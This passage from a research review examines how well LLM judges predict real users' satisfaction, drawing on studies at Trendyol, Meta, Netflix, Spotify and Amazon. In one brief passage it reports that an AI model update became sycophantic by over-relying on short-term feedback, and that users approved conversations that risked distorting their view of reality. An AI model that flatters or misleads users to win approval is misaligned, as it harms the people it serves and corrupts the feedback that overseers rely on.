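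Two annotators identified this feedback fairly consistently, with a kappa of 0.74 when sorting messages into positive, negative and no feedback. GPT-4o-mini did much worse at separating feedback from other messages. It found 36% of the feedback, and 61% of the messages it flagged were feedback. Its accuracy of 41.6% implies that about two-thirds of all the messages contained feedback, so messages picked at random would have contained feedback slightly more often than the ones it flagged. Newer models may do better, but a company should test its detector on its own conversations before trusting the counts.

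Nam and colleagues took a simpler approach and had Gemini 1.5 Flash rate the sentiment of developers' messages. About 7% of turns were negative and 1% positive, together 13 times as many as received a thumbs vote. The researchers had to separate pasted error messages from the developers' own words because the error messages had looked like anger. Human labels matched the model's on 85% of negative turns, 69% of positive ones and 75% of neutral ones. The errors on neutral turns matter most because those turns are so common. If the researchers chose which turns to check based on the model's labels, as seems likely, the model missed positive or negative sentiment in about 19% of all turns, more than twice the share in which it correctly identified any.

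Even correctly detected feedback may be a poor measure of an answer's quality. Liu, Zhang and Choi found that the requests leading to praise were slightly more toxic than average, partly because some users praised the assistant for answering requests it should have refused. Other feedback adds a requirement the user hadn't mentioned. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) gives the example of someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend had a model decide whether each piece of negative feedback would apply to everyone asking the same question, and it decided that only 47.9% would. A human reviewer accepted 86% of the decisions in a sample.

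The rest still helps measure satisfaction, since the person who wanted a vegan recipe didn't get one, but it is less suitable for testing a judge that is given only the first request.

### Satisfaction inferred by a model

Some products use a model to estimate satisfaction for every conversation. MLflow's *LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM and Agent Evaluation* describes UserFrustration, a built-in judge that checks whole conversations for signs such as an assistant repeating itself without making progress. Intercom's CX Score rates every "meaningful interaction" without a survey and lists reasons for the rating, such as "answer quality" or "strong emotion".

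Fin presents the score as a fuller and more consistent view of customers than surveys provide.

These scores are a model's estimates, whereas a thumbs-down or a survey rating is the user's own report. An estimate is more reliable when the user states an opinion, such as "this is useless". If the user leaves without comment, the model has to infer that opinion from the user's question and the assistant's replies, as a helpfulness judge does.

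Checking a helpfulness judge against another model's guess at user satisfaction is circular, because both models may give high scores to thorough, polite replies and miss the blank tracking page. The formula for judges, raters and users also applies to two models and a user. If each model's scores correlate with satisfaction at only 0.3, but the parts of the scores unrelated to satisfaction correlate with each other at 0.8, the two models' scores will correlate at about 0.82. A company could easily mistake that for strong evidence that its judge predicts satisfaction. Some of the agreement is also built in when the satisfaction score is partly based on answer quality.

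Don-Yehiya and colleagues found evidence that models miss some of the same errors. They inserted errors into answers to 500 difficult questions and had a smaller and a larger model repair the answers, both with and without simulated user feedback. They selected the pairs of repairs in which only the one made with feedback had worked. Gemini 3.1 Pro preferred the working repair in 80.9% of the smaller model's pairs but only 54.6% of the larger model's, presumably because the errors that the larger model missed were harder to spot.

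The larger model, Gemini 3 Flash, also judged the smaller model's pairs. It was right on 87.7% of the pairs whose error it had fixed without feedback, and on 72.2% of those where it had needed feedback. A judge is therefore more likely to miss a fault that a similar assistant can't find without the user's help.

On real conversations, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the successful repair in only 34% of the larger model's pairs and 54% of the smaller model's. These figures are less certain because another model labeled which repairs had succeeded, and its agreement with human annotators was low (kappa of 0.24).

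A model's estimate of user satisfaction can be useful if it draws on evidence that the helpfulness judge doesn't have. For example, a shop could give one model only the customer's later messages and give the judge only the customer's question and the reply. Before relying on the estimates, the shop would need to compare them with customers' own ratings, including ratings from some customers who wrote nothing after the reply.

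### Answers, conversations and products

A customer can dislike an answer but be satisfied with the conversation. Suppose the assistant misunderstands her twice, then finds her parcel and arranges delivery. She might give the first two replies a thumbs-down, the third a thumbs-up, and the conversation five stars. Averaging her votes on the replies would give 33% positive, because each reply counts equally.

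Satisfaction with a product develops over months and depends on things that no transcript contains, such as whether the parcel arrived. Short-term approval can even be misleading. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI says that an update to the model relied too much on short-term feedback and didn't fully account for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) found that users gave higher approval ratings to conversations with more potential to disempower them, for example by distorting their view of reality.

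Long-term figures also need to account for people who leave. If 800 of the shop's 1,000 customers are satisfied and half of the dissatisfied ones stop using the assistant, satisfaction among current users rises from 80% to 89%, although nobody's opinion has changed. The shop can avoid this mistake by surveying the same customers each time, including those who have left.

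## Judge scores compared with users' own verdicts

Judge models agree only weakly with the people who asked the questions when scoring individual answers. In several studies, average judge scores match user behavior more closely, but most of those studies concern film synopses, recommendations or product changes rather than an assistant's replies.

### Trendyol's shopping assistant

*Whom to Trust?* (Türkmen and Keleş, 2026) compared the verdicts of judge models with about 150,000 votes from shoppers on Trendyol, Türkiye's largest e-commerce platform. Trendyol's assistant answers questions about products by retrieving similar past questions and answers and writing a short reply based on them. Shoppers can then vote on whether the reply satisfied them, and those who say no can pick one of four reasons.

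Each judge received the shopper's question, the retrieved questions and answers, the reply and the assistant's instructions. The prompt also contained ten worked examples, which the researchers chose as the set that gave the best agreement on a separate sample. The judge returned a yes or no for satisfaction and, for each no, one of the same four reasons.

Shoppers were satisfied with 77.2% of the replies. The last two columns of the table follow from the published figures.

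| Judge model | Judged satisfactory | Agreement with shoppers | Cohen's kappa | Share of dissatisfied shoppers caught | Share of flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 64.5% | 0.15 | 49% | 32% |
| o4-mini | 76.3% | 72.5% | 0.23 | 42% | 40% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.6% | 73.5% | 0.20 | 34% | 40% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 78.7% | 75.0% | 0.27 | 42% | 45% |

A rule that labelled every shopper satisfied would agree with shoppers 77.2% of the time, more than any of the judges. Its kappa would be 0, though, because it would never identify a dissatisfied shopper. Claude passed 78.7% of replies and shoppers passed 77.2%, so they would agree 65.6% of the time by chance (0.787 × 0.772 + 0.213 × 0.228). They actually agreed 75.0% of the time, which gives Claude a kappa of (0.750 − 0.656) / (1 − 0.656), or 0.27, about a quarter of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

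o4-mini's result may be the most misleading, because its two kinds of error almost cancelled out. It misjudged about 275 of every 1,000 replies, passing about 133 that had left shoppers dissatisfied and failing about 142 that had satisfied them. Its average of 76.3% is still within a point of the true rate, so a dashboard built on it would look accurate.

The judges' verdicts still carry some information. If Trendyol's staff read replies at random, 23% would come from dissatisfied shoppers, compared with 45% if they read only those that Claude flagged. The judge is therefore useful for choosing which replies to review, though it would be a poor substitute for asking the shopper.

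The margins of error suggest that Gemini and Claude each graded only about 10,000 of the replies, while GPT-4o and o4-mini graded nearly all of them. Only shoppers who chose to vote are counted, so non-response bias may affect both the 77.2% and the agreement figures.

### What the judges and shoppers reacted to

Judges and shoppers also gave different reasons for dissatisfaction. Each column covers the replies that the shoppers or that judge considered unsatisfactory.

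| Reason | Shoppers | GPT-4o | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 4 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insufficient or incomplete | 62.3% | 37.4% | 45.1% | 45.7% | 59.1% |
| Unclear | 15.7% | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Misleading or incorrect | 14.2% | 62.0% | 52.9% | 52.8% | 39.2% |
| Irrelevant | 7.8% | 0.4% | 1.8% | 0.7% | 0.9% |

GPT-4o labeled about 22% of all replies misleading or incorrect. Shoppers did so for about 3%, if those who gave a reason were typical. A team that relied on GPT-4o's reasons would work mainly on accuracy, although most unhappy shoppers wanted a fuller answer.

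Türkmen and Keleş attribute the difference to the retrieved evidence, which only the judges received. Shoppers rarely complain about errors they can't notice. The evidence may also explain why the judges found almost nothing unclear, since a cryptic reply is easier to follow alongside its source.

The researchers recommend letting several judges vote and combining the result with users' feedback. Voting could reduce errors peculiar to one judge, but it would not catch the complaints about clarity, because all four judges missed nearly all of them.

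The next table shows the difference in satisfaction between groups of replies, in percentage points. A negative number means satisfaction was higher for the second group.

| Groups compared | Shoppers | GPT-4o | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 4 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short replies vs long | 13.7 | −1.0 | 10.4 | 6.6 | 9.9 |
| Relevant evidence vs weak | 18.5 | 34.3 | 34.5 | 30.6 | 39.0 |
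| Product questions vs seller questions | 13.0 | 2.3 | 6.1 | 7.2 | 11.8 |
| Factual questions vs commands | 3.8 | 1.7 | 1.4 | −8.2 | −10.8 |

Shoppers were satisfied with 80.3% of short replies but only 66.6% of long ones. GPT-4o's figures were nearly the same for both, at 64.9% and 65.9%. Shoppers may not have disliked length itself, since harder questions may need longer replies. Either way, a company using GPT-4o would not have learned that its long replies satisfied shoppers less often.

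When the retrieved evidence was weak, the judges passed only 35% to 53% of replies, while 61% of shoppers were satisfied. The prompt helps to explain the gap, because it required judges to penalise any reply other than "I am sorry, I do not know" when the evidence was irrelevant or insufficient. They therefore had to mark down a confident guess, even though the shopper might have been happy with it.

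The same rule could also have the opposite effect. Some shoppers wrote to the assistant as if it were the seller, with requests like "send red color". The judges' instructions were to reward "I don't know" here too. Gemini and Claude passed about 88% of replies to these commands, well above their rates for factual questions, while shoppers were slightly less satisfied with them. GPT-4o and o4-mini had the same instructions but didn't show this pattern.

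Trendyol's judges were therefore partly checking whether the assistant had followed company policy, so some of their disagreement with shoppers comes from the rubric. Refusing to guess may well be the right policy, but scores from a prompt that asked only about the shopper's reaction might have matched shoppers' verdicts more often.

Türkmen and Keleş argue that shoppers' votes are unreliable when the evidence is weak, because shoppers can't see that evidence. This is a good reason not to use the votes to measure accuracy, but they are still a valid record of satisfaction, since a shopper who believed a wrong answer was satisfied when she voted.

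On questions about a particular seller's shipping or packaging, o4-mini agreed with shoppers 65.7% of the time, compared with 64.9% for always answering "satisfied", a difference within the margin of error.

### Researchers and programmers

Asking a judge directly whether the user would be satisfied doesn't necessarily help. Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* with MyScholarQA, their "deep research" tool, which searches scientific papers and writes a long report. It first infers a profile of the researcher from papers she has chosen. It then proposes ways to tailor the report, which she can accept, edit or reject.

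The tool did well in an evaluation with simulated users and Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge. For example, the judge found 97% of the statements in the profiles consistent with the papers they cited. One of the researchers checked a sample without seeing the judge's verdicts and reached the same verdict in 88% of cases.

The team then interviewed 21 computer scientists, all existing users of such tools, while they tried this one with their own questions. They gave 1,044 verdicts on the profiles, proposals and reports, 73% of them favourable. Many of their complaints were about things the judge had never checked. Some statements in the profiles were true but unimportant to the researcher, or described one paper as if it represented all her work. The most common complaint about the proposals was that they would narrow the report too much.

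Those complaints might only have required better rubrics, so Balepur and colleagues wrote some. They defined each common type of error and asked four judge models whether the user would be satisfied in that respect. The judges received six examples and the same context as the user. For every output that a user disliked, the test included two that the same user liked, one of them chosen for its similar style. A judge that always predicted "satisfied" would therefore be right about 67% of the time.

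No judge did significantly better than that for any of the nine most common errors. Giving the judges fewer examples didn't help, and neither did leaving out the definitions and asking only whether the user would be satisfied.

A judge would have to be right about 81% of the time to count as significantly better than the baseline, given 100 outputs for one kind of error and a correction for testing four judges on nine errors. The result rules out very good judges, but a judge with a modest ability to predict satisfaction could also have failed. The matched style made the test harder than ordinary monitoring, where good and bad answers often look different.

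Wong, Bhandari and colleagues (2025), in *A Note on Code Quality Score*, report similar difficulty at Meta, where an assistant reviews programmers' code changes and points out possible problems. The programmers press thumbs-up or thumbs-down to show whether they agree. The team trained a judge, based on Llama 3.1 70B, on programmers' written criticisms of earlier reviews, then tested it on 100 reviews with a thumbs-up and 100 with a thumbs-down.

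The trained judge predicted 62% of the votes correctly, compared with 56% for the original model and 50% for guessing. With 200 reviews, each model's figure has a margin of error of about 7 points, so the original model may have been no better than chance. Training on users' own criticisms seems to have helped only a little.

Because Meta's sample was balanced and Trendyol's was not, their agreement rates aren't directly comparable. A fairer comparison averages a judge's accuracy on answers that users liked with its accuracy on answers they disliked. On that measure, Trendyol's judges range from 59% for GPT-4o to 63% for Claude 4 Sonnet, close to the 62% for Meta's trained judge. Judges of this generation are therefore likely to predict individual votes only a little better than chance.

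Newer judges may be considerably better. The best model without special training scored 75% in Hong and colleagues' balanced test on logs from a Chinese assistant. If it recognised good and bad replies as well at Trendyol as in that test, it would agree with about 83% of shoppers' votes, more than a judge that always answered "satisfied". But the Chinese assistant's users asked different questions, and their feedback may have been easier to predict.

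Newer judges can also closely match annotators' ratings of user satisfaction. In *GAUGE* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had rank correlations of 0.85 and 0.83 with the scores of three human annotators, who were not the users themselves.

### Netflix's synopses

The most favourable evidence comes from Netflix, which uses LLM judges to check the synopses that help its members choose what to watch. *Evaluating Netflix Show Synopses with LLM-as-a-Judge* (Netflix TechBlog, 2026) describes separate judges that pass or fail each synopsis on qualities including tone, clarity, precision and factuality. For factuality, several judges each check one kind of fact, such as the plot, the cast or awards, and the synopsis fails if any of them finds an error.

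Netflix first had to get its own writers to agree. Three writers scored about 1,000 synopses, and their early agreement was low. Netflix replaced a four-point scale with a pass-or-fail score, let the writers consult past examples and kept a searchable list of common errors. After eight rounds, the writers agreed about 80% of the time.

The judges matched the final labels for about 600 synopses at least 85% of the time. They matched those labels more often than the writers agreed with one another, probably in part because the labels combined several writers' opinions. A language model combined the opinions, and writers reviewed the cases of substantial disagreement, so the labels may lean slightly towards a language model's judgments.

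Netflix then compared the scores with two measures of member behaviour. The take fraction is how often members who see a synopsis start watching the title. The abandonment rate is how often they start but soon stop. A synopsis that makes a dull film sound thrilling might raise both, so the two measures are more informative together than either is alone. Netflix had already found in A/B tests that both can serve as proxies for whether members keep their subscriptions.

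A popular series attracts viewers whatever its synopsis says, so comparing different titles would reveal little. Most titles on Netflix have several synopses, however, and the analysis compares only synopses of the same title. In simplified form, it estimates β in

difference in viewing = β × difference in judge score

Higher scores, especially for precision and clarity, were associated with more viewing and less abandonment. Netflix calls the prediction "promising" but doesn't say in the post's text how much viewing changes when a score rises. Netflix also reports that a weighted combination of the criteria gave a statistically useful signal. If it chose the weights using the same viewing data, the signal would be somewhat weaker on new synopses.

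Netflix says it lacks "clean, experimental variation" in the judges' scores, so synopses with higher scores may also differ in ways the judges don't measure. For example, clearer synopses may also be more likely to mention a famous actor. A stronger test would make only the wording of a synopsis clearer and show each member either the original or the new version at random.

Thousands of people may read the same synopsis, so its take fraction averages out their tastes and moods, whereas only one customer reads an assistant's reply about her parcel, and her reaction may not be typical. The take fraction also measures how often people watched the film, which is different from whether they said the synopsis was good.

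### Netflix's recommendation explanations

*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, August 2026) reports an experiment by Netflix researchers with a similar judge. Their system tells members why it has recommended a title, usually by comparing it with something they have watched. Three judges each check one essential criterion. Netflix doesn't disclose their underlying model. If an explanation fails, the writing model receives the judge's reason and tries again, up to three times. The system drops any explanation that still fails.

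In a five-week test covering tens of millions of people, Netflix showed these explanations to some members and no explanations to others. Members who saw explanations watched 0.2% more content that was new to them, and the share of their sessions that ended with them playing something was 0.3% higher. Both increases were statistically significant. They are relative, so if 50% of sessions ended in a play without explanations, about 50.15% would with them.

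The experiment provides good evidence that this system of explanations changes what members do, but almost no evidence about the judges' contribution, because no group saw explanations that the judges hadn't checked. Unchecked explanations might have worked just as well, or they might have annoyed people. To find out, Netflix would need a third group that saw the writing model's unchecked explanations.

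It would be hard to tell from the existing data whether better scores lead to more viewing, because every explanation that members saw had passed all three criteria, so there were no failures to compare. Kong and colleagues recognise part of this problem. They ran the experiment because, they write, agreement between judges and people is necessary but not sufficient for explanations to benefit users.

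In Netflix's weekly checks, at least three people rated each of about 300 explanations. The judges' agreement with the majority stayed within the range Netflix had set from the raters' own results, but reviewers kept finding explanations that passed every essential criterion and still read as confusing or oddly framed.

### A metric that penalised extra facts

A judge can also undervalue answers that users like. Pasquali's *When LLM-as-Judge Metrics and User Preferences Diverge* (2025), a short practitioner report, describes a system whose answers were only 55% correct according to a model-graded metric. In A/B tests, users preferred the system more than 70% of the time.

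The metric compared each answer with a reference answer and counted any additional fact as an error. Suppose the shop's reference says that a parcel will arrive on Thursday and that the customer must sign for it. A reply gives both facts and adds, correctly, that the courier will text her an hour before and that a neighbour can sign. With the F1 formula, a common way to combine missing and extra facts, its score is

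correct facts / (correct facts + ½ × (extra facts + missing facts)) = 2 / (2 + ½ × 2) = 0.67

A reply that gave only the day and left out the signature would score 1 / (1 + ½ × 1), or 0.67, the same as the generous reply.

Pasquali switched to a metric that distinguishes between answers that add to the reference, omit part of it, match it or contradict it. Accuracy on this metric was 78%, which Pasquali considers much closer to the users' preferences.

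The new metric is clearly more sensible, but the similarity between 78% and 70% is not evidence for it, because accuracy describes one system's answers while preference compares two systems. A system that was right 55% of the time could easily win 70% of comparisons against a worse one. It would be more convincing if the new metric's scores rose and fell with preferences across several versions of the system. Pasquali mentions a correlation analysis of this kind but doesn't give its results.

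Pasquali's users seem to have liked the extra information, but Trendyol's shoppers were less satisfied with long replies, so no single correction for length would have worked for both groups.

### Single answers, groups of answers and whole systems

A judge that is often wrong about individual answers can still detect a change in the average. The published figures for Trendyol imply that o4-mini passed 82% of the replies that satisfied shoppers and 58% of those that didn't. If these rates never changed, its average would be

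judged satisfaction = 0.58 + 0.23 × true satisfaction

If true satisfaction fell from 77% to 67%, the judged figure would fall by only 2.3 points. With 10,000 replies a month, the margin of error on the change would be about 1.2 points, so Trendyol could detect the fall but would badly underestimate its size.

The rates do change. Shoppers' satisfaction was 13.7 points higher for short replies than for long ones, so the formula predicts a gap of 3.2 points in o4-mini's verdicts, but the actual gap was 10.4. For replies with relevant evidence compared with those with weak evidence, the formula predicts a gap of 4.3 points, but the actual gap was 34.5.

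The judges got the direction right in 13 of the 16 comparisons in the table of groups, probably because some things, such as weak evidence, lead to replies that both judges and shoppers rate poorly. But these things may affect judge scores far more than user satisfaction. If Trendyol improved its retrieval of past answers, for example, judge scores would probably rise much more than satisfaction. Satisfaction might also fall without any change in GPT-4o's average if Trendyol only made its replies longer.

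Agreement between judges and people often seems even higher when whole systems are compared. *Do LLM-judges Align with Human Relevance in Cranfield-style Recommender Evaluation?* (2025) ranked film recommendation systems twice, once using a judge's labels of which films were relevant and once using people's. Kendall's tau between the rankings was 0.87, so they agreed on the order of about 94% of system pairs.

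In *A/B Agent* (2026), DeepSeek V4.1 Flash graded proposed product strategies without access to the results of their later A/B tests. Its overall scores correlated at 0.67 with those results. Given one strategy that helped and one that hurt, it would score the helpful one higher about 87% of the time. These are some of the strongest results for any judge against real outcomes, but a product strategy is very different from a reply to a customer.

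Such results depend on how different the systems are. In *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation*, Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues (2026) asked 216 people, recruited online, and 14 judge models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and Mistral Large 3, to rate explanations of film recommendations. Grok's ratings were closest to people's, with an average Kendall's tau of 0.41.

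The researchers also compared average ratings for five explanation styles. People and judges both rated the same style lowest, by a wide margin. But the style the judges rated highest came only fourth among people, and the two rankings agreed on 7 of the 10 pairs, a tau of 0.40. Averaging did not improve the ranking. People's averages for their top four styles were within 0.14 points of each other on a five-point scale, so there was little real difference to detect.

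The participants were raters, not users of a film service, so the study did not measure satisfaction directly. It does suggest that when a company compares two versions of an assistant, a judge will probably detect if one is much worse. The judge is less likely to pick the better of two good versions, which is the choice most updates involve.

### Running the judge on A/B tests

A company can measure how well its judge predicts users' reactions by running the judge on data from its existing experiments. Spotify's *Better Experiments with LLM Evals* distinguishes verification, in which a judge checks that an output meets a standard, from validation, in which an experiment tests whether a change has the intended effect on users. Spotify suggests using judges to discard weak ideas before an A/B test, then running the same judges on the test's data to see whether users did better with the version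 the judges preferred.

Spotify's figures show why the second step matters. Only about 12% of its A/B tests end with the company releasing a change that worked. Teams roll back about 42% of launched experiments to prevent harm to something they weren't trying to improve, such as session length or crash rates. Spotify says no offline evaluation had flagged those problems.

Suppose the shop tests new instructions for its assistant on half of its customers. The judge grades the replies to both halves, and the shop sends both groups the same satisfaction survey. If the judge's helpfulness score rises by 0.2 points and satisfaction rises too, the score has correctly predicted satisfaction once. If satisfaction stays the same, the judge may be giving higher scores for something that customers don't care about.

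One test is weak evidence because it gives only one change in score and one change in satisfaction. After 20 tests, a correlation of 0.5 between those changes would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.07 to 0.77. A large company could run enough tests in months, but the shop might need years. In the meantime, the shop could compare scores with survey answers for individual conversations. Those data accumulate much faster, but they wouldn't show whether changes in score and satisfaction go together across tests.

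Here too, a judge can achieve high accuracy by always predicting the more common outcome. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) points out that published collections of A/B tests consist mostly of successes, so a judge that always prefers the changed web page is right about 75–85% of the time. At Spotify, where few tests lead to a release, a judge that always predicted failure would be right about 88% of the time but would never identify a change worth releasing.

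If the company adjusts the judge's prompt after seeing the results, the judge will appear to predict them better than it really can. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (2026) describes a similar check, for a model that predicts engagement with conversational AI, that avoids this problem by fixing all predictions before any user sees the new version.

If the shop A/B tests only versions with high judge scores, the narrow range of scores (range restriction) will make even a good judge seem to predict little. The shop would also never discover that its judge had rejected something customers would have liked. It could avoid both problems by occasionally testing a harmless version that the judge had scored poorly, such as one with shorter, plainer replies.

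## Fitting metrics to user feedback

A company that has both judge scores and customers' votes can keep its rubrics and judge model, and use the votes to fit a formula that weights the scores to predict satisfaction. This usually improves the predictions, but most of the published gains are in predicting raters' verdicts, not users'.

### Learning the weights

The simplest version is a linear regression. The shop collects a few hundred replies with votes, counts each thumbs-up as 1 and each thumbs-down as 0, and finds the weights that bring the predictions closest to the votes. With invented numbers, the result might be

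predicted satisfaction = −0.10 + 0.16 × helpfulness + 0.04 × tone + 0.002 × grammar

where the judge scores each criterion from 1 to 5. The delivery reply scored 4 for helpfulness, 4 for tone and 5 for grammar, so its predicted satisfaction is 0.71. The customer who pressed thumbs-down was among the 29% of voters whom the formula expects to dislike such a reply.

The weights can reverse the order that a plain average would give:

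| Reply | Helpfulness | Tone | Grammar | Plain average | Predicted satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polished but unhelpful | 2 | 5 | 5 | 4.00 | 43% |
| Helpful but clumsy | 5 | 3 | 3 | 3.67 | 83% |

For yes-or-no votes, analysts more often use logistic regression, which keeps every prediction between 0 and 1, but the idea is the same.

Customers may care about grammar even though its weight is only 0.002. The low weight may only reflect range restriction, meaning that grammar scores varied too little to show an effect, or the judge may grade grammar too inaccurately for its scores to predict anything.

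Weights are also hard to interpret when criteria overlap. If the helpfulness and tone scores correlated at 0.93, each weight would be about 2.7 times as uncertain as if the scores were unrelated, although the predictions might still be good. Hong and Potteiger (2026), in *Dimensionality in Satisfaction Ratings*, had GPT-4.1 annotate about 9,000 customer-support conversations for overall satisfaction and four narrower qualities, such as the outcome and the customer's effort. In 385 conversations that customers had rated, the overall score correlated with their ratings at about 0.65. Adding the narrower scores did not improve the prediction, though they may still help staff work out what went wrong.

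The weights reflect the preferences of whoever supplied the verdicts. *Autorubric* (2026) uses regression on students' total exam marks to recover the points that teaching assistants gave for each criterion. On three of the four questions, the regression explained at least 98.5% of the variation, which is unsurprising because the graders had mostly added up points, and customers don't form opinions that way. In *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026), a language model sets the weights by comparing the importance of each pair of criteria. This can improve on equal weights, but it uses no user feedback.

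### Two earlier methods

*Interpretable User Satisfaction Estimation for Conversational Systems with Large Language Models* (Lin, Neville and colleagues, 2024) used feedback to write the rubric itself. Its method, SPUR, started with about 400 conversations that users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot had liked or disliked. GPT-4 listed up to three signs of satisfaction or dissatisfaction in each conversation, then condensed its lists into ten signs of each, such as thanking the assistant or repeating a question. In new conversations, GPT-4 scored every sign it found from 1 to 10. SPUR added up the scores for satisfaction and subtracted those for dissatisfaction, without fitting any weights.

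SPUR's F1 score was 75.4 out of 100, compared with 68.3 for GPT-4 without the rubric, but a plain regression on numerical summaries of the text reached 73.3. The Copilot rubric also transferred poorly to three other systems, whose satisfaction labels came from annotators. Writing new rubrics for those systems raised F1 by 9% to 21%. Lin's team did fit weights to the signs when it had much more data, up to 90,000 conversations, and adding the weighted signs to the text summaries improved the predictions.

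Many of the signs SPUR uses appear in the user's own messages, so it has less evidence when someone leaves after one answer. *LLM-guided Plan and Retrieval* (2025) found that SPUR did poorly at estimating satisfaction message by message. Researchers still use it for comparison, as in the *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (2026). *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (2026) learns criteria from experts' comments on particular passages rather than from a single judgment of the whole text.

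*LLM-Rubric* (Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues, 2025) kept the rubric fixed and fitted the weights. GPT-3.5 answered nine questions about each conversation, and a small neural network learned to predict each annotator's satisfaction rating from those answers. The training data were 741 ratings that 24 paid annotators gave to simulated conversations. For the test, 13 of the annotators asked a technical-support assistant their own questions and rated the 223 resulting conversations. These annotators were users of the assistant, but they were paid to ask about assigned topics.

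On a four-point scale, GPT-3.5's own satisfaction score had a typical error of 0.90, and the method reduced this to 0.42. Always predicting the average rating gave an error of 0.82. Hashemi and colleagues conclude that the method explains about three-quarters of the variation in ratings. Yet its predictions had a correlation of only 0.35 with the ratings, which would normally mean that it explains about 12% of the variation. This may be because they calculated the correlation separately for each annotator, in which case most of the gain would come from knowing which annotators were generous. Removing the annotator-specific weights did raise the error to 0.60, more than any other change they tested. A shop rarely has a history of ratings for the customer it is serving, so it couldn't expect the full gain.

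The study's question about redundancy added almost nothing, since leaving it out changed the error only from 0.422 to 0.424. GPT-3.5's redundancy scores had a correlation of just 0.03 with the annotators' own, so this may be because the judge couldn't detect redundancy rather than because the annotators didn't care about it.

### AutoMetrics

*AutoMetrics* (Ryan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines the two ideas by writing new criteria and fitting weights to them. The method is for teams with fewer than 100 pieces of feedback.

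A language model first generates 17 candidate metrics from the task description and the feedback. Ten are single criteria, five are full rubrics, one uses graded examples, and one is a judge prompt that software has optimised. For product descriptions, the candidates included tone of voice and the use of search keywords.

AutoMetrics then adds 48 existing metrics. Running them all would take a lot of compute, so a search tool and a language model use short descriptions of the metrics to select the 30 most relevant. With fewer than 80 pieces of feedback, the software uses only the generated metrics by default, because weak existing metrics can match a small sample by chance.

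The last step is partial least squares, a type of regression that copes with many overlapping inputs. In the version AutoMetrics uses, after standardising the scores,

weight of a metric ∝ its correlation with the feedback

AutoMetrics keeps the five metrics with the largest weights, refits the formula and removes any generated metric whose weight is negative. It then reports the weights to the user.

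These weights are more stable than those of an ordinary regression, but they are easy to mistake for causal effects. Suppose helpfulness correlates with satisfaction at 0.5, and tone correlates with satisfaction only because it correlates with helpfulness at 0.8. Tone will then correlate with satisfaction at 0.4 and get 80% as much weight as helpfulness, while an ordinary regression with enough data would give it none. A team that read the weights as causal might spend months improving tone without making users more satisfied.

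Ryan and colleagues tested the method on five datasets. The table gives Kendall's tau with the open-weight model Qwen3-32B as judge.

| Task | Verdict to predict | Plain judge | AutoMetrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified sentences | raters' scores | 0.294 | 0.316 |
| Chatbot answers | raters' helpfulness scores | 0.334 | 0.342 |
| Product descriptions | graders' thumbs-up or thumbs-down | 0.272 | 0.382 |
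| Travel plans | ratings of the finished plan | 0.276 | 0.365 |
| Code completions | whether programmers accepted the suggestion | 0.025 | 0.145 |

Only the code completion data records what users did. The travel ratings probably come from people who had worked on the plans with an assistant, which would make them users too, but there are only 72 plans. The rest of the evidence is about raters.

The paper's headline result is a correlation up to 33.4% higher than a plain judge's, and it comes from the product descriptions. The figures in the table imply about 40%, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The relative gain is far larger for code completions, but only because the plain judge's correlation was very low. A single existing metric, chosen for its performance on separate data, reached a correlation of 0.138 on the code completions, nearly as high as AutoMetrics. Fitting therefore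 added little to choosing one good metric on this task, which is the clearest test with users.

Performance levelled off at about 80 pieces of feedback on the three datasets where Ryan's team varied the amount. If customers rate 3% of answers, collecting 80 ratings requires about 2,700 answers. At the 0.6% rate that Nam's team found at Google, it would require over 13,000. The plateau means only that this method stopped improving. Eighty ratings are still too few to measure a weak correlation precisely, since a measured correlation of 0.2 would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.02 to 0.40.

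### Amazon's surrogate index

Amazon researchers used fitted weights to answer a harder question, whether an update to a chatbot had made users more satisfied. Zhao, Patterson and colleagues, in *From Metrics to Meaning*, had six automatic scores for every answer:

- how closely the answer kept to its sources
- how relevant the sources were
- how relevant the answer was
- how much of the question the sources covered
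- how much of the question the answer covered
- how little the answer repeated itself

Ratings were much scarcer. Users rated about 3% of answers overall. In February, before the update, they rated 58 of 1,413 answers, and 10 of those ratings were positive. In March, after the update, they rated 212 of 6,616 answers, and 31 of those ratings were positive.

The researchers' solution was a surrogate index, which economists developed to estimate long-term effects from short-term measures. They fitted a model that predicts a rating from the six scores, using the answers that had ratings. They then applied it to answers with and without ratings:

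estimated effect = average predicted rating after the update − average predicted rating before it

This depends on three assumptions. The first is that the update affects ratings only through the six scores. Zhao and colleagues rightly argue that users react to an answer's qualities, not the version number, but none of the scores covers tone, readability or speed. The second is that the users before and after the update were comparable. Users didn't choose their version, but the number of questions more than quadrupled in a month, so the people asking and their questions may well have changed. The third is that the model holds equally for answers that users rated and answers they didn't, which could easily be false because of non-response bias.

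The researchers compared the index with a direct estimate from the ratings alone, adjusted for some characteristics of the users.

| Questions | Direct estimate | Ratings | Surrogate index | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One theme | −0.362 | 200 | −0.029 | 1,264 |
| All themes | +0.164 | 134 | −0.059 | 3,302 |

The second row has fewer ratings because it covers a random sample of questions from each theme. All four estimates are statistically significant. For the single theme, where the update added source articles, both methods show satisfaction falling. Across all themes, one method shows it rising and the other shows it falling.

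Zhao and colleagues attribute both gaps to self-selection among voters. They consider the index less biased than the direct estimates because it covers answers that nobody rated.

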